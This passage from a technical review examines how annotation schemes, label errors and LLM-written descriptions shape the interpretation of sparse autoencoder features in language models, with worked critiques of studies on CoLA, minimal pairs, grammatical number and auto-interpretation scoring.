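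The researchers randomly flipped between 0 and 50% of the training labels and tested both probes on correct labels. On average, the probe with sparse features had no meaningful advantage at any noise level, and it performed worse as the noise increased. Sparse features therefore offer no general protection against bad labels. But the experiment covers only random errors, not the systematic ones that can make the wrong feature score highest.

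### A feature that disagreed with the labels

Kantamneni and colleagues also found a sparse feature that seemed to expose errors in CoLA (the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability), an established dataset that labels example sentences from the linguistics literature as grammatical or ungrammatical. The feature, one of about a million in its autoencoder, appeared to fire on ungrammatical text and had an AUC of 0.76. Many of the sentences it fired on despite a "grammatical" label looked wrong, such as "He will can go" and "An example of these substances be tobacco". Logistic regression on the raw activations picked out similar sentences.

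To check the labels, the researchers had three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) judge 1,000 random CoLA sentences and took the majority vote as correct. The vote differed from CoLA's label on 25% of the sentences. CoLA's creators had found 13% disagreement in a similar check with native speakers.

The researchers then trained three classifiers on CoLA's original labels. One used the single feature, one used 128 sparse features, and one was logistic regression on the raw activations. All three classifiers and CoLA's own labels had about the same accuracy on held-out sentences when scored against the majority vote. On the sentences where the vote contradicted CoLA, the single-feature classifier did best, followed by the 128-feature classifier. Logistic regression did considerably worse than either.

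The observed order of the scores doesn't show that the feature tracks grammaticality better than CoLA's labels do, because one would expect roughly the same order even if the feature had no special connection with grammar. There are only two possible labels, so on every disputed sentence the majority's answer is the opposite of CoLA's. A classifier that reproduced CoLA perfectly would score zero on these sentences, and a coin toss would score about 50%. Any classifier that follows the labels less closely scores higher automatically. Logistic regression can adjust thousands of weights to fit CoLA's labels, while a classifier with one feature can adjust little more than a threshold, so one would expect it to follow the labels less closely.

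The overall accuracy is more informative. Let d be the share of disputed sentences, u the rate at which a classifier departs from CoLA on them, and v the rate at which it departs from CoLA on the rest. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=(1-d)(1-v)+d\,u$$

Measured against the judges, CoLA's own accuracy is 1 − d, where d is the share of sentences on which CoLA and the judges disagree. The feature, used as a classifier, matches that accuracy only if du = (1 − d)v, where u is the share of disputed sentences on which it sides with the judges and v is the share of the other sentences on which it contradicts both. For d = 0.25, v must be a third of u, so a feature that sided with the judges on 60% of the disputed sentences would match CoLA's accuracy if it were wrong on 20% of the others.

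Equal accuracy also implies that about half of the feature's disagreements with CoLA are on disputed sentences. If it disagreed at random, only a quarter would be, so the feature does help to find labels that the judges reject. But the same reasoning applies to the other two classifiers, which were about as accurate. The feature's lead on the disputed sentences therefore mostly reflects how often it disagrees with CoLA.

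Label errors can't fully explain the feature's modest AUC of 0.76, because the feature agreed with only about three-quarters of the corrected labels, and a perfect detector would agree with all of them. The AUC alone couldn't show this. If the two classes were equally common and a quarter of the labels were flipped at random, a perfect detector would have an AUC of 0.75.

The corrected labels are also open to doubt because the judging models, like other annotators, apply their own norms. They rejected "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which puts the verb phrase first for emphasis, a literary construction that linguists generally accept. They also rejected "I don't remember what all I said?", although "what all" is normal in some American dialects and the question mark may be the only problem. The judging models and the feature may share a bias against rare constructions,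 since the feature comes from a language model trained on similar text.

In a stronger test, speakers or linguists would judge a sample of sentences without seeing the labels or the feature's activations. The sample would need to include sentences on which the feature and CoLA agree. Researchers should also adjust the classifiers' thresholds so that the classifiers all differ from CoLA's labels equally often.

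### Correct labels on unfamiliar text

The same researchers tested how well probes transfer to text unlike their training data. Of their eight test datasets, two were harder versions of grammaticality and logical entailment tests, three changed the language, and three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Each dataset had 300 examples. Logistic regression on raw activations often transferred better than a probe that used sparse features.

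One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and didn't fire on the French one. The labels can't explain the drop, because anyone can check whether the phrase is present. The feature may detect the English phrase well, in which case only its description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors", is too broad. Similarly, a feature that matches past-tense labels in an English treebank may respond only to English past-tense forms.

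A feature can also match a correct label by accident. One feature separated short texts from long ones with an AUC of 1.00 and identified several news topics with an AUC of about 0.99. The researchers attribute both results to text length. Position in the sentence could have a similar effect in a treebank, as it did for the features Bondielli and colleagues found that fired on the first word whatever its class.

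### Exact word classes in an artificial language

*Projecting Assumptions* used a small two-layer transformer trained on strings from an artificial grammar with subject–verb–object order. The grammar determines each word's class, so the labels contain no annotation error. The researchers then trained four types of autoencoder on the model's activations and looked for features that matched the classes.

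Two widely used types of sparse autoencoder, ReLU and JumpReLU, produced features with F1 scores below 1, and the sparsity level that gave the best score differed between classes. A new type, SpaDE, produced features with a perfect F1 score.

The difference comes from the rule each autoencoder uses to activate a feature. ReLU computes a weighted sum of the activations and replaces negative results with zero, so the feature fires everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU requires the sum to exceed a threshold, but the boundary is still flat. If the activations for a word class form a cluster that no flat boundary can separate from the others, a single feature can't fire on the whole class without also firing on other words. SpaDE instead measures distances from a set of learned reference points, so its features can be limited to the region around a cluster.

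In an experiment with artificial clusters in two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU features had an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but their F1 never exceeded 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. TopK, another common type of sparse autoencoder, keeps the same number of features active for every input. This suits some word classes better than others, because the activations of different classes vary along different numbers of dimensions.

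The labels were correct, and SpaDE's perfect scores show that the activations distinguished the word classes, so the other autoencoders must be responsible for their lower scores. A mismatch between a feature and a category can therefore come from the autoencoder rather than from the annotation or the model. The autoencoder could also make one annotation scheme look better than another. If a flat boundary could separate prepositions and subordinating conjunctions from all other words, but not from each other, ReLU features would match Penn's single IN tag better than UD's two classes, regardless of which scheme was linguistically better.

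The experiment can't show how much of the mismatch in a large model has this cause. Its word classes don't overlap, whereas many words in natural language, such as "since", belong to more than one class. The researchers also warn that SpaDE can produce overly specialised features and don't claim it is the best design for all purposes.

### Known words in known positions

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) tested larger models on English sentences of the form "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]". The subjects and objects came from a list of 77 occupations, and the verbs from a list of five. Each true category was a pair of a word and a position, such as "actor" as subject, so labeling required no annotators or parser.

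They trained an ordinary TopK autoencoder on each model's representation of the sentence, and a supervised version with an extra penalty that pushed its features towards the known categories. They measured feature quality as the probability that a feature is more active when its category is present than when it is absent, which is essentially AUC. The table also gives R², the share of the variation in the activations that the ordinary autoencoder reconstructed.

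| Model | R², ordinary | Quality, ordinary (%) | Quality, supervised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.98 | 72.5 | 99.99 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.99 | 92.6 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.98 | 80.8 | 99.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 94.1 | 99.8 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.98 | 94.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 97.9 | 99.5 |

All the ordinary autoencoders reconstructed the activations well, but their features matched the categories to very different degrees. The supervised results show that features matching the categories were possible in every model, but, as Zhang and McCoy point out, an ordinary autoencoder's training does not favor them. It might use one feature for "actor" in any position, or one for all medical occupations, and still describe the sentences accurately. Exact labels rule out annotation error, but the researcher still decides which categories to look for.

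The quality measure is also insensitive to grammar. Suppose a feature fires equally whenever "actor" appears, whether as subject or object. Only about 1 in 77 random sentences with a different subject has "actor" as its object, so the feature would score about 99% for "actor" as subject despite ignoring position. Comparing only sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" would reveal the problem, because the feature would fire equally on both.

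### Features selected from contrasting sentences

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the property under test, such as two sentences that contain the same words in different roles. Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) used minimal pairs in *LinguaLens* to search for features of Llama 3.1 8B that correspond to 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. For each phenomenon they wrote five pairs by hand, used language models to expand the set to 50, and then edited and cross-checked the results. One pair for "to be" as a linking verb is "My grandmother was a nurse" and "My grandmother worked as a nurse".

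They first kept the quarter of features whose average activation changed most between the two sentences. They then counted each feature as on or off according to a threshold and calculated two probabilities:

$$PS=P(\text{on with}\mid\text{off without}),\qquad PN=P(\text{off without}\mid\text{on with})$$

In each pair, the "with" sentence has the phenomenon and the "without" sentence lacks it. Suppose a feature is off in 40 of the 50 "without" sentences and on in the partners of 32 of those 40. PS is then 32/40, or 0.80. If the feature is on in 42 of the 50 "with" sentences, PN is 32/42, or 0.76. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.78. A feature that is on in every sentence would have a PN of zero.

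GPT-4o then examined the ten highest-scoring features and rejected any whose activations did not fit the phenomenon. Three linguists reviewed 290 such decisions, and their judgments matched GPT-4o's in 279 cases (96%). Across four representative layers, the selected features' average scores were 0.82 for English syntax, 0.75 for English morphology, 0.86 for Chinese syntax, and 0.64 for Chinese morphology.

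The pairs do not always isolate the intended property. A feature that fired on every "was", including the auxiliary in "was running", would still distinguish the two sentences about the grandmother. Another pair replaces "stabilize the situation" with "stable the situation", which is ungrammatical, so a feature for ungrammatical text would also respond to the change.

Jing and colleagues tested three features on similar constructions. The past-tense feature fired on all 80 past-tense examples and on none of the examples with "-er", "-ing", "-less" or "-ness". This is good evidence that the feature doesn't respond to suffixes in general. But the controls did not include participles such as "painted" in "a painted door", so a feature that responds to the ending "-ed" could have passed this test.

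### Changing the selected features

The researchers also set the activation of a few of the features to 10 to strengthen them, or to zero to remove them, while the model generated text. GPT-4o then judged whether the property had become more or less prominent. As a control, they did the same with random features from the same layer. The table gives the percentage of trials with the intended change.

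| Property | Strengthened, selected feature | Strengthened, random feature | Removed, selected feature | Removed, random feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12 | 4 | 48 | 44 |
| Linking verb | 52 | 24 | 48 | 40 |
| Causality | 32 | 20 | 40 | 36 |
| Simile | 72 | 52 | 48 | 52 |
| Politeness | 60 | 32 | 44 | 20 |

The paper reports 50 trials per property, so a difference of 4 points is two texts. The standard error of a difference between two rates near 50% is about 10 points. The evidence is fairly strong for politeness in both directions and for strengthening linking verbs, but weak for past tense and causality. Removing the simile feature had slightly less effect than removing random ones. The paper's conclusion that all the tested features have clear causal effects is therefore too strong.

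The high activation value is another problem. The past-tense feature comes from layer 8, where the selected English morphology features had an average peak activation of 0.35, so a value of 10 is nearly 30 times that average. The resulting text contained more past-tense forms but was barely coherent. Brinkmann and colleagues had the same difficulty with unnaturally strong interventions in their translation experiment.

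### Theoretical choices in minimal pairs

Minimal pairs avoid some disputes between annotation schemes. The root of "My grandmother was a nurse" differs between UD and SUD, but a researcher can compare the sentence with the other sentence in its pair without choosing between these analyses or assigning a class to every word.

Jing and colleagues took their phenomena from textbooks, so their list still contains other theoretical choices. They describe "noun clauses" as subordinate clauses that function as nouns, a traditional analysis that not all grammarians accept. They define extraposition as moving a heavy subject or object to the end of the clause, which assumes that the phrase starts elsewhere. They also include the "first conditional", a category from English teaching that combines "if", a present tense and "will".

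The choice of contrasting sentence can hide a feature, just as the choice of label can. The list has separate entries for possession with "'s" and with "of". The second sentence of a pair should keep the meaning of the first, so a natural partner for "the king's crown" is "the crown of the king". A feature for possession in general would fire on both, and so would fail the test for either entry. The search would find only features that separate the two forms, and a researcher might conclude that the model has no general representation of possession.

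Classification also affects broader conclusions. Jing and colleagues report that Chinese and English share more features for semantics and pragmatics than for morphology and syntax. To make this comparison, they had to decide which phenomena in the two languages were equivalent and which branch of linguistics each belonged to. Only two of the 24 matched sets concerned morphology.

### Singular and plural

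*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (November 2026) uses minimal pairs to study a single distinction in much more depth. It uses sentences such as "The man that the dog bites" and "The men that the dog ...", and tests whether the model favours singular or plural verbs as the next word by comparing the probabilities of 367 pairs of verb forms, such as "is" and "are". The researchers used spaCy only to exclude words that are often nouns, so its errors could affect which verbs were tested but not the measured preferences.

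Let B be the model's preference for singular verbs. The researchers took a feature's value from the singular sentence, inserted it into the plural one, and measured how far the preference moved:

$$\text{strength}=\frac{B(\text{plural, feature replaced})-B(\text{plural})}{B(\text{singular})-B(\text{plural})}$$

A strength of 1 means the single change made the plural sentence behave like the singular one. They also did the reverse. The table shows the strongest number feature of each model's embeddings in sentences like those above.

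| Model | Plural made singular | Singular made plural |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.69 |

These three features are all more active on plural nouns. Of the embedding features that passed the study's tests, only one, in Llama, was more active on singular nouns. The researchers conclude that the models mark plural and treat singular as the default. UD labels English nouns as either singular or plural. A search for the features that best match each label would therefore find good plural features and poor singular ones. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model hardly represents singular, even though the absence of a plural feature on a noun could identify it as singular.

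The autoencoder could produce some of this asymmetry, because its constant bias vector could absorb whatever is typical of nouns, including singular number, and leave features to represent departures from it. In the interventions on Pythia and Gemma, removing plural features usually had more effect than adding them, which is separate evidence for a plural-only representation. Llama showed the opposite pattern, so the evidence there is less consistent.

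Pythia's plural features also differ in meaning. One is most active on people and organisations ("children", "companies"), another on objects ("lamps", "trucks"), and a third on words connected with art, religion and learning ("songs", "churches"), so each would have low recall for UD's plural label. The researchers suspect that their autoencoders split some features that should have been one. In the sentences used for the table, eight embedding features passed the test in Pythia, three in Gemma and two in Llama.

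The study also shows why a successful intervention is not enough to establish a feature's role. One feature strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers forced it to fire at the end of sentences with a relative clause. But without this intervention, its activation varied with the number of the noun inside the clause ("dog" in "The man that the dog bites"), not that of the main subject. The researchers therefore also required a feature's natural activations to differ clearly between singular and plural sentences.

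### How reliable label-based scores are

Even with correct labels, a score can be a poor measure of an autoencoder's quality. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested common scores on synthetic activations with 16,384 known features. He trained 35 autoencoders and compared their scores on classification tasks with how closely their features matched the directions of the true ones. In some tasks, the label was whether one true feature was active. In others, the label combined two or three true features, just as "the letter L" might combine separate features for the capital and the small letter.

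The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and true quality, where 1 would mean that the scores put the autoencoders in exactly the right order. It covers true features common enough that the autoencoders would be expected to learn them.

| Task | Probe with 1 feature | Probe with 4 features | Probe with 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One true feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Combination of true features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

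Scores from a single feature were less reliable for combined categories than for simple ones. Penn's IN tag might be a combined category for a model that represents prepositions and subordinating conjunctions separately. The pattern reversed with 16 features, partly because almost every autoencoder exceeded 99% accuracy on the simple tasks, which left little difference to measure. The number of features a study allows per category can therefore affect which autoencoder looks best.

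The autoencoders had 4,096 features each, so they could not represent all 16,384 true features separately. The scores had little or no positive correlation with quality for the rarer true features. A search may therefore find no feature that matches a rare grammatical category because the autoencoder has too few features, even if the labels are correct and the model represents the category.

Scores also varied when Chanin evaluated the same autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B five times with different random seeds. On a standard benchmark with five datasets and one feature per probe, one run each could reliably distinguish two autoencoders only if they differed by at least 3.5 percentage points. A version based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this threshold to 0.4 points. Bhalla and colleagues used a different measure for the one-point gain in grammatical information they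 reported, but repeated runs would help show whether it exceeds the noise.

Comparing similar designs is even harder. Chanin trained four variants of one autoencoder design three times each, and a different variant scored highest on the standard one-feature benchmark in each of the three sets of runs. A researcher who trained each variant once and chose between them by their scores on word-class labels could easily mistake this variation between runs for an effect of the design.

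## Feature descriptions made without a parser

Many researchers describe sparse features without using a treebank or a parser. They show a language model some texts on which a feature fires and ask what the texts have in common. This avoids parser errors, and nobody has to decide in advance whether "before" is a preposition or a conjunction. But the explaining model learned its grammatical terms from text that people wrote, so its descriptions can still reflect grammatical theory.

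### How a language model describes and scores a feature

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, used this method on 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B that fire mainly in one of 15 languages. They ran multilingual text through the model and recorded where each feature fired, then gave GPT-4.1 the examples with each feature's 40 strongest activations, each with 32 tokens of context, and asked for a description.

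To score the description, a language model used it to try to predict the feature's behaviour on 100 examples. The feature fired in 50 of them, at various strengths, and not in the rest. In "detection" scoring, the model judged whether the feature fired anywhere in the text. In "fuzzing", it judged only whether the feature fired on some highlighted words.

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Median accuracy was 75% for detection and 76% for fuzzing, with an average precision of 0.85 and an average recall of 0.64. The researchers attribute the low recall to building descriptions from a feature's strongest examples but testing them on weaker ones too. In one extreme case, a feature fired in 997 Korean texts from each of two datasets. GPT-4.1 described it as marking names, numerals and key terms connected with King Sejong and the Korean alphabet. In detection, that description had a precision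 of 1.00 and a recall of 0.04.

This kind of scoring has an advantage over a treebank because it compares the description with the feature's activations rather than a gold label. If "prepositions" is the wrong word for what the feature responds to, the evaluator should predict the activations poorly.

However, the evaluator's definition of "preposition" can affect the score, much as UD's labels did. Suppose the description of the invented "before" feature is "prepositions of time", in Huddleston and Pullum's broad sense. An evaluator that used their definition could score 100% in fuzzing. One that used the traditional definition would reject the 30% of uses in which a clause follows, or 15 of the 50 positive examples. Even if it correctly rejected every negative example, its accuracy would be only 85%.

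A vague description can also score well. If the description were "function words" and half of the words highlighted in the negative examples were function words, the evaluator would accept all 50 positive examples and 25 of the negative ones. That is an accuracy of 75%, about the median in the study. The study's high precision and lower recall suggest that its descriptions were more often too narrow than too broad.

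### Traditional grammar in the descriptions

Nine of the 13 descriptions that Andrylie and colleagues published as illustrations refer to a word class or a part of a word, such as "suffixes", "auxiliary verbs" or "proper nouns". Several combine many categories. For example, GPT-4.1 presented one English feature as a single feature of style that responds to "structural elements in formal or factual writing", including numbers, conjunctions, prepositions, punctuation and proper nouns. UD puts these in at least five classes, so a comparison with UD labels would probably make the feature look like a mixture.

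The researchers' own summaries use the same vocabulary, including "function words" and "inflectional endings". They call both "has" and "been" auxiliary verbs in a sentence that begins "Hamilton has been the primary songwriter", a choice they made without using a treebank. UD would also tag this "been" as an auxiliary, but many school grammars would call it the main verb.

A borrowed term may still be accurate. GPT-4.1 described one Turkish feature as marking verb endings in Romance languages, because its strongest examples were Italian. In Turkish text, the feature also fires on verb endings, such as "muşlar" in "bulmuşlar" ("they apparently found") and "ecek" in "geçecek" ("will pass"), among other places. The term "verb endings" seems to fit well, but the restriction to Romance languages is wrong.

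The term "relative pronoun" may be too narrow for a Japanese feature whose description emphasises parts of Bulgarian relative pronouns, such as "който" ("who" or "which"). One of the feature's strong examples is "когато" ("when"), which isn't a relative pronoun. The feature might respond to a wider group of words that introduce clauses, or to letter sequences that these words share. The description doesn't show which, but testing the feature on Bulgarian words with similar spellings and different functions could.

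Some of the vocabulary may come from the explaining model's instructions. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reprints two widely used prompts, each with three sample answers. In one prompt, a sample answer is "present tense verbs ending in 'ing'", for a feature that fires on parts of "reappearing acts" and "escaping the studio". Traditional grammar would call both verb forms present participles, not present-tense verbs. In the other prompt, two of the three sample answers mention nouns or comparative adjectives. Both prompts therefore give the explaining model grammatical terms, one of them doubtful, before they present the feature.

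### A restricted language for descriptions

Boggust and colleagues wanted descriptions that were shorter and less ambiguous than ordinary sentences. After examining thousands of features by hand, they designed a pattern language with four main elements.

| Element | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms such as "color", "colors" and "coloring" |
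| Field | `[:field color:]` | Words related in meaning, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | Colour words in political text, as in "a blue state" |

Patterns can follow one another, a vertical bar means "or", and a question mark makes an element optional. For example, one feature of GPT-2 fires on variants of "expected to". Its description is `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, which covers any form of "expect" followed directly by "to". It excludes "expected rain", which lacks "to", and "hoped to", which has a different verb. It does not classify "to" as a preposition, a particle or any other part of speech.

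The language can avoid some disputes between annotation schemes. The invented "before" feature would be written as `[:symbol after:]|[:symbol before:]|[:symbol since:]`, which supporters of UD, Penn or the Cambridge grammar could all accept. A symbol can also be part of a word, such as "ing".

Other grammatical distinctions are harder to express. A lexeme groups the forms of a single word, so it can't represent past tense, which is a form shared by many words. The language has no element for past tense, subjects, heads or clauses, so it has no direct way to say that a feature fires on "before" only when a clause follows. An explaining model could write `[:field past-tense verbs:]`, because a field accepts any text, but that would use the traditional category without defining it. Even the lexeme element involves a theoretical choice, since some grammarians would treat the "coloring" of "coloring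 book" as a separate noun, not as a form of "color".

Boggust and colleagues evaluated the language by describing 100 features per layer from GPT-2 and from two autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, using GPT-4o-mini to write and score the descriptions. They compared the patterns with two kinds of ordinary description, which the explaining model wrote from either a list of tokens with their activations or running text with the active tokens marked. The table gives the average scores for GPT-2.

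| Score | Ordinary, from token list | Ordinary, from marked text | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Detection | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Fuzzing | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Faithfulness | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

Clarity measures whether texts written to fit the description activate the feature more than random texts do. Faithfulness measures whether the description fits the model's output when researchers strengthen the feature.

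According to the paper's abstract, the patterns match the accuracy of natural language. But their average scores were lower than those of the marked-text descriptions in 17 of the 18 comparisons across the three autoencoders, and they passed a formal test for being no more than 5% worse in only five. The restriction apparently reduces accuracy, though part of the gap may come from the evaluator, which had only a brief explanation of the pattern language and sometimes misread it.

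A small study with people was more favourable to the patterns. Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI specialists descriptions of features and asked them to write, for each feature, three phrases that should activate it and one similar phrase that shouldn't. The 12 features were chosen because both their patterns and their ordinary descriptions were accurate. On nine of them, participants did as well or better with the patterns. The extra detail in ordinary descriptions sometimes misled participants. The description of the "expected to" feature mentioned anticipation, so one participant thought "the phrase expected to" would not activate it, but that phrase activated the feature strongly.

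### Reading a feature's direction

*SAEVerbalizer* and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* avoid activating texts when they interpret a feature. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained language models to name a feature from its direction **v**ᵢ alone. They add the direction to the model's activations while it reads a fixed prompt that ends with "The target concept is:". At each of the prompt's last four tokens, the activation **h** becomes

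$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,\bar n\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_i\rVert}$$

Here n̄ is the average length of the activation vectors at those tokens, and α, normally 0.2, sets the strength of the addition. The later layers process the altered activations, and the model writes a short description.

Without training, the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote descriptions that agreed with existing ones for only 1% to 3% of features. Training on 48,000 pairs of features and descriptions raised agreement to 52%, 56% and 81% in three test sets. On another autoencoder for the same layer, agreement was 57% to 66% without further training.

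The training data reintroduces human categories. Its descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of feature descriptions that language models wrote from texts that activated the features. Meng and colleagues checked 200 of the collection's features by hand, and only 23 had both a coherent pattern and an accurate description. They used another language model to remove poor examples, but that model also had to judge what counted as a specific linguistic or structural role.

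The test is also lenient, because the model that judged agreement was told to accept descriptions broader or narrower than the reference. "Function words" would therefore count as agreeing with "prepositions", and "conjunctions" with "subordinating conjunctions". An agreement of 81% is thus weak evidence that the trained model draws grammatical boundaries correctly.

In some selected cases, the trained model's description was more precise than Neuronpedia's. For a feature that always fired most strongly on "forever", Neuronpedia had "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the trained model wrote "forever". But the model also used doubtful grammatical terms. It called one feature "gu- prefix", although the feature fires at the start of unrelated words such as "guarana" and "Gucci". In grammar, a prefix is a meaningful part of a word, so "words beginning with gu" would be safer. The model described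 another feature as "mere followed by a qualifier", but the examples mostly had a noun phrase after "mere".

### What a feature does to the model's output

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use the weights of the autoencoder and the language model, without texts or an explaining model. Each feature has an encoder direction **r**ᵢ, which determines what activates it, and the direction **v**ᵢ that it adds when it fires. For every token t in the vocabulary, they calculate two scores:

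$$\text{input}_i(t)=\mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_t,\qquad \text{output}_i(t)=N(\mathbf{v}_i)\cdot\mathbf{u}_t$$

The vector **e**ₜ is the embedding of token t, **u**ₜ is the vector the model uses to score t as the next token, and N is the model's final normalisation step. A high input score means the token tends to activate the feature, and a high output score means the feature makes the model more likely to predict the token.

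The ten tokens with the highest output scores for one Gemma 2 9B feature include "your", "yours" and equivalents in Korean, Thai and Lithuanian. A researcher can describe the feature from this list without deciding whether "your" is a pronoun or a determiner.

Liu and Deng call a feature "semantic" if its top tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met these conditions on the output side. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output-side share rose from near zero in the early layers to over 50% in the last, while the input-side share started high and fell quickly. A researcher who looked only at output scores could therefore conclude that Llama's early features have no token-level meaning.

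Two tests checked the classification. In the first, Llama 3 70B labeled the lists of tokens as coherent or not without being shown the results, and its agreement with the classification averaged a κ of 0.83. The second compared the effect of removing a semantic feature with that of removing a comparable non-semantic feature while Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B processed text. In 88% to 100% of these pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the semantic feature changed the score of its top token more. This is direct evidence that the semantic features affect the output, which neither a treebank match nor a good detection score provides.

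The definition of "semantic" still depends on human judgment. Liu and Deng set the thresholds after inspecting features by hand, and they included similar spelling as a condition because it reflects what people expect. That condition suits "your" and "yours" but not grammatical classes, whose members may have little spelling in common, such as the prepositions "of", "in", "at" and "by" or the past-tense verbs "went", "said" and "took". A feature that promoted all prepositions or all past-tense verbs would probably fail, and might also spread its effect over too many tokens. Unlike a treebank search, which favours features that match grammatical classes, this filter favours features for single words and their variants.

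A researcher can still inspect the full token scores of a rejected feature, but someone would have to name what "of", "in", "at" and "by" have in common. Features may also matter for relations between words without favouring any recognisable tokens, so Liu and Deng separately calculate how a feature affects attention in the next layer.

### Whether the explaining model's habits matter

Boggust and colleagues provide the nearest evidence on how much a description depends on who or what writes it. They took five features from each layer of GPT-2 and generated five descriptions of each, using different random samples of the activating texts. Semantic regexes were identical 34% of the time, descriptions from token lists 12%, and descriptions from marked text never. Differently worded descriptions can mean the same thing, and the marked-text ones were much longer, so they were unlikely to match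 exactly. Still, a researcher who finds "conjunctions" in a single description should check whether the term recurs when the explaining model sees other examples.

The prompt clearly affects the scores. For GPT-2, the same explaining model scored much higher on clarity with marked text than with token lists. But the two methods also differed in their instructions, sample answers and number of texts, so the grammatical terms in the prompts may have had no effect.

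Boggust and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-4o, as both the explaining model and the evaluator, for 520 features. Clarity rose from 0.45 to 0.59 for descriptions from token lists and hardly changed for the other two methods. Because both roles changed together, their effects can't be separated. The result also covers only scores, so it doesn't show whether one model writes "preposition" where the other writes "conjunction".

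A direct test would describe the same features from the same texts using three prompts, with sample answers in UD's terms, in the Cambridge grammar's terms, or without grammatical terms. Three evaluators, one given UD's definitions, one given the Cambridge grammar's, and one given none, would then score every description. If the descriptions changed with the prompt, and each scored best with the matching evaluator, the terminology would be affecting both the descriptions and their scores. Andrylie and colleagues paid about $5 to describe their 540 features and $45 to score them. At those prices, three sets of descriptions and nine rounds of scoring would cost about $420.
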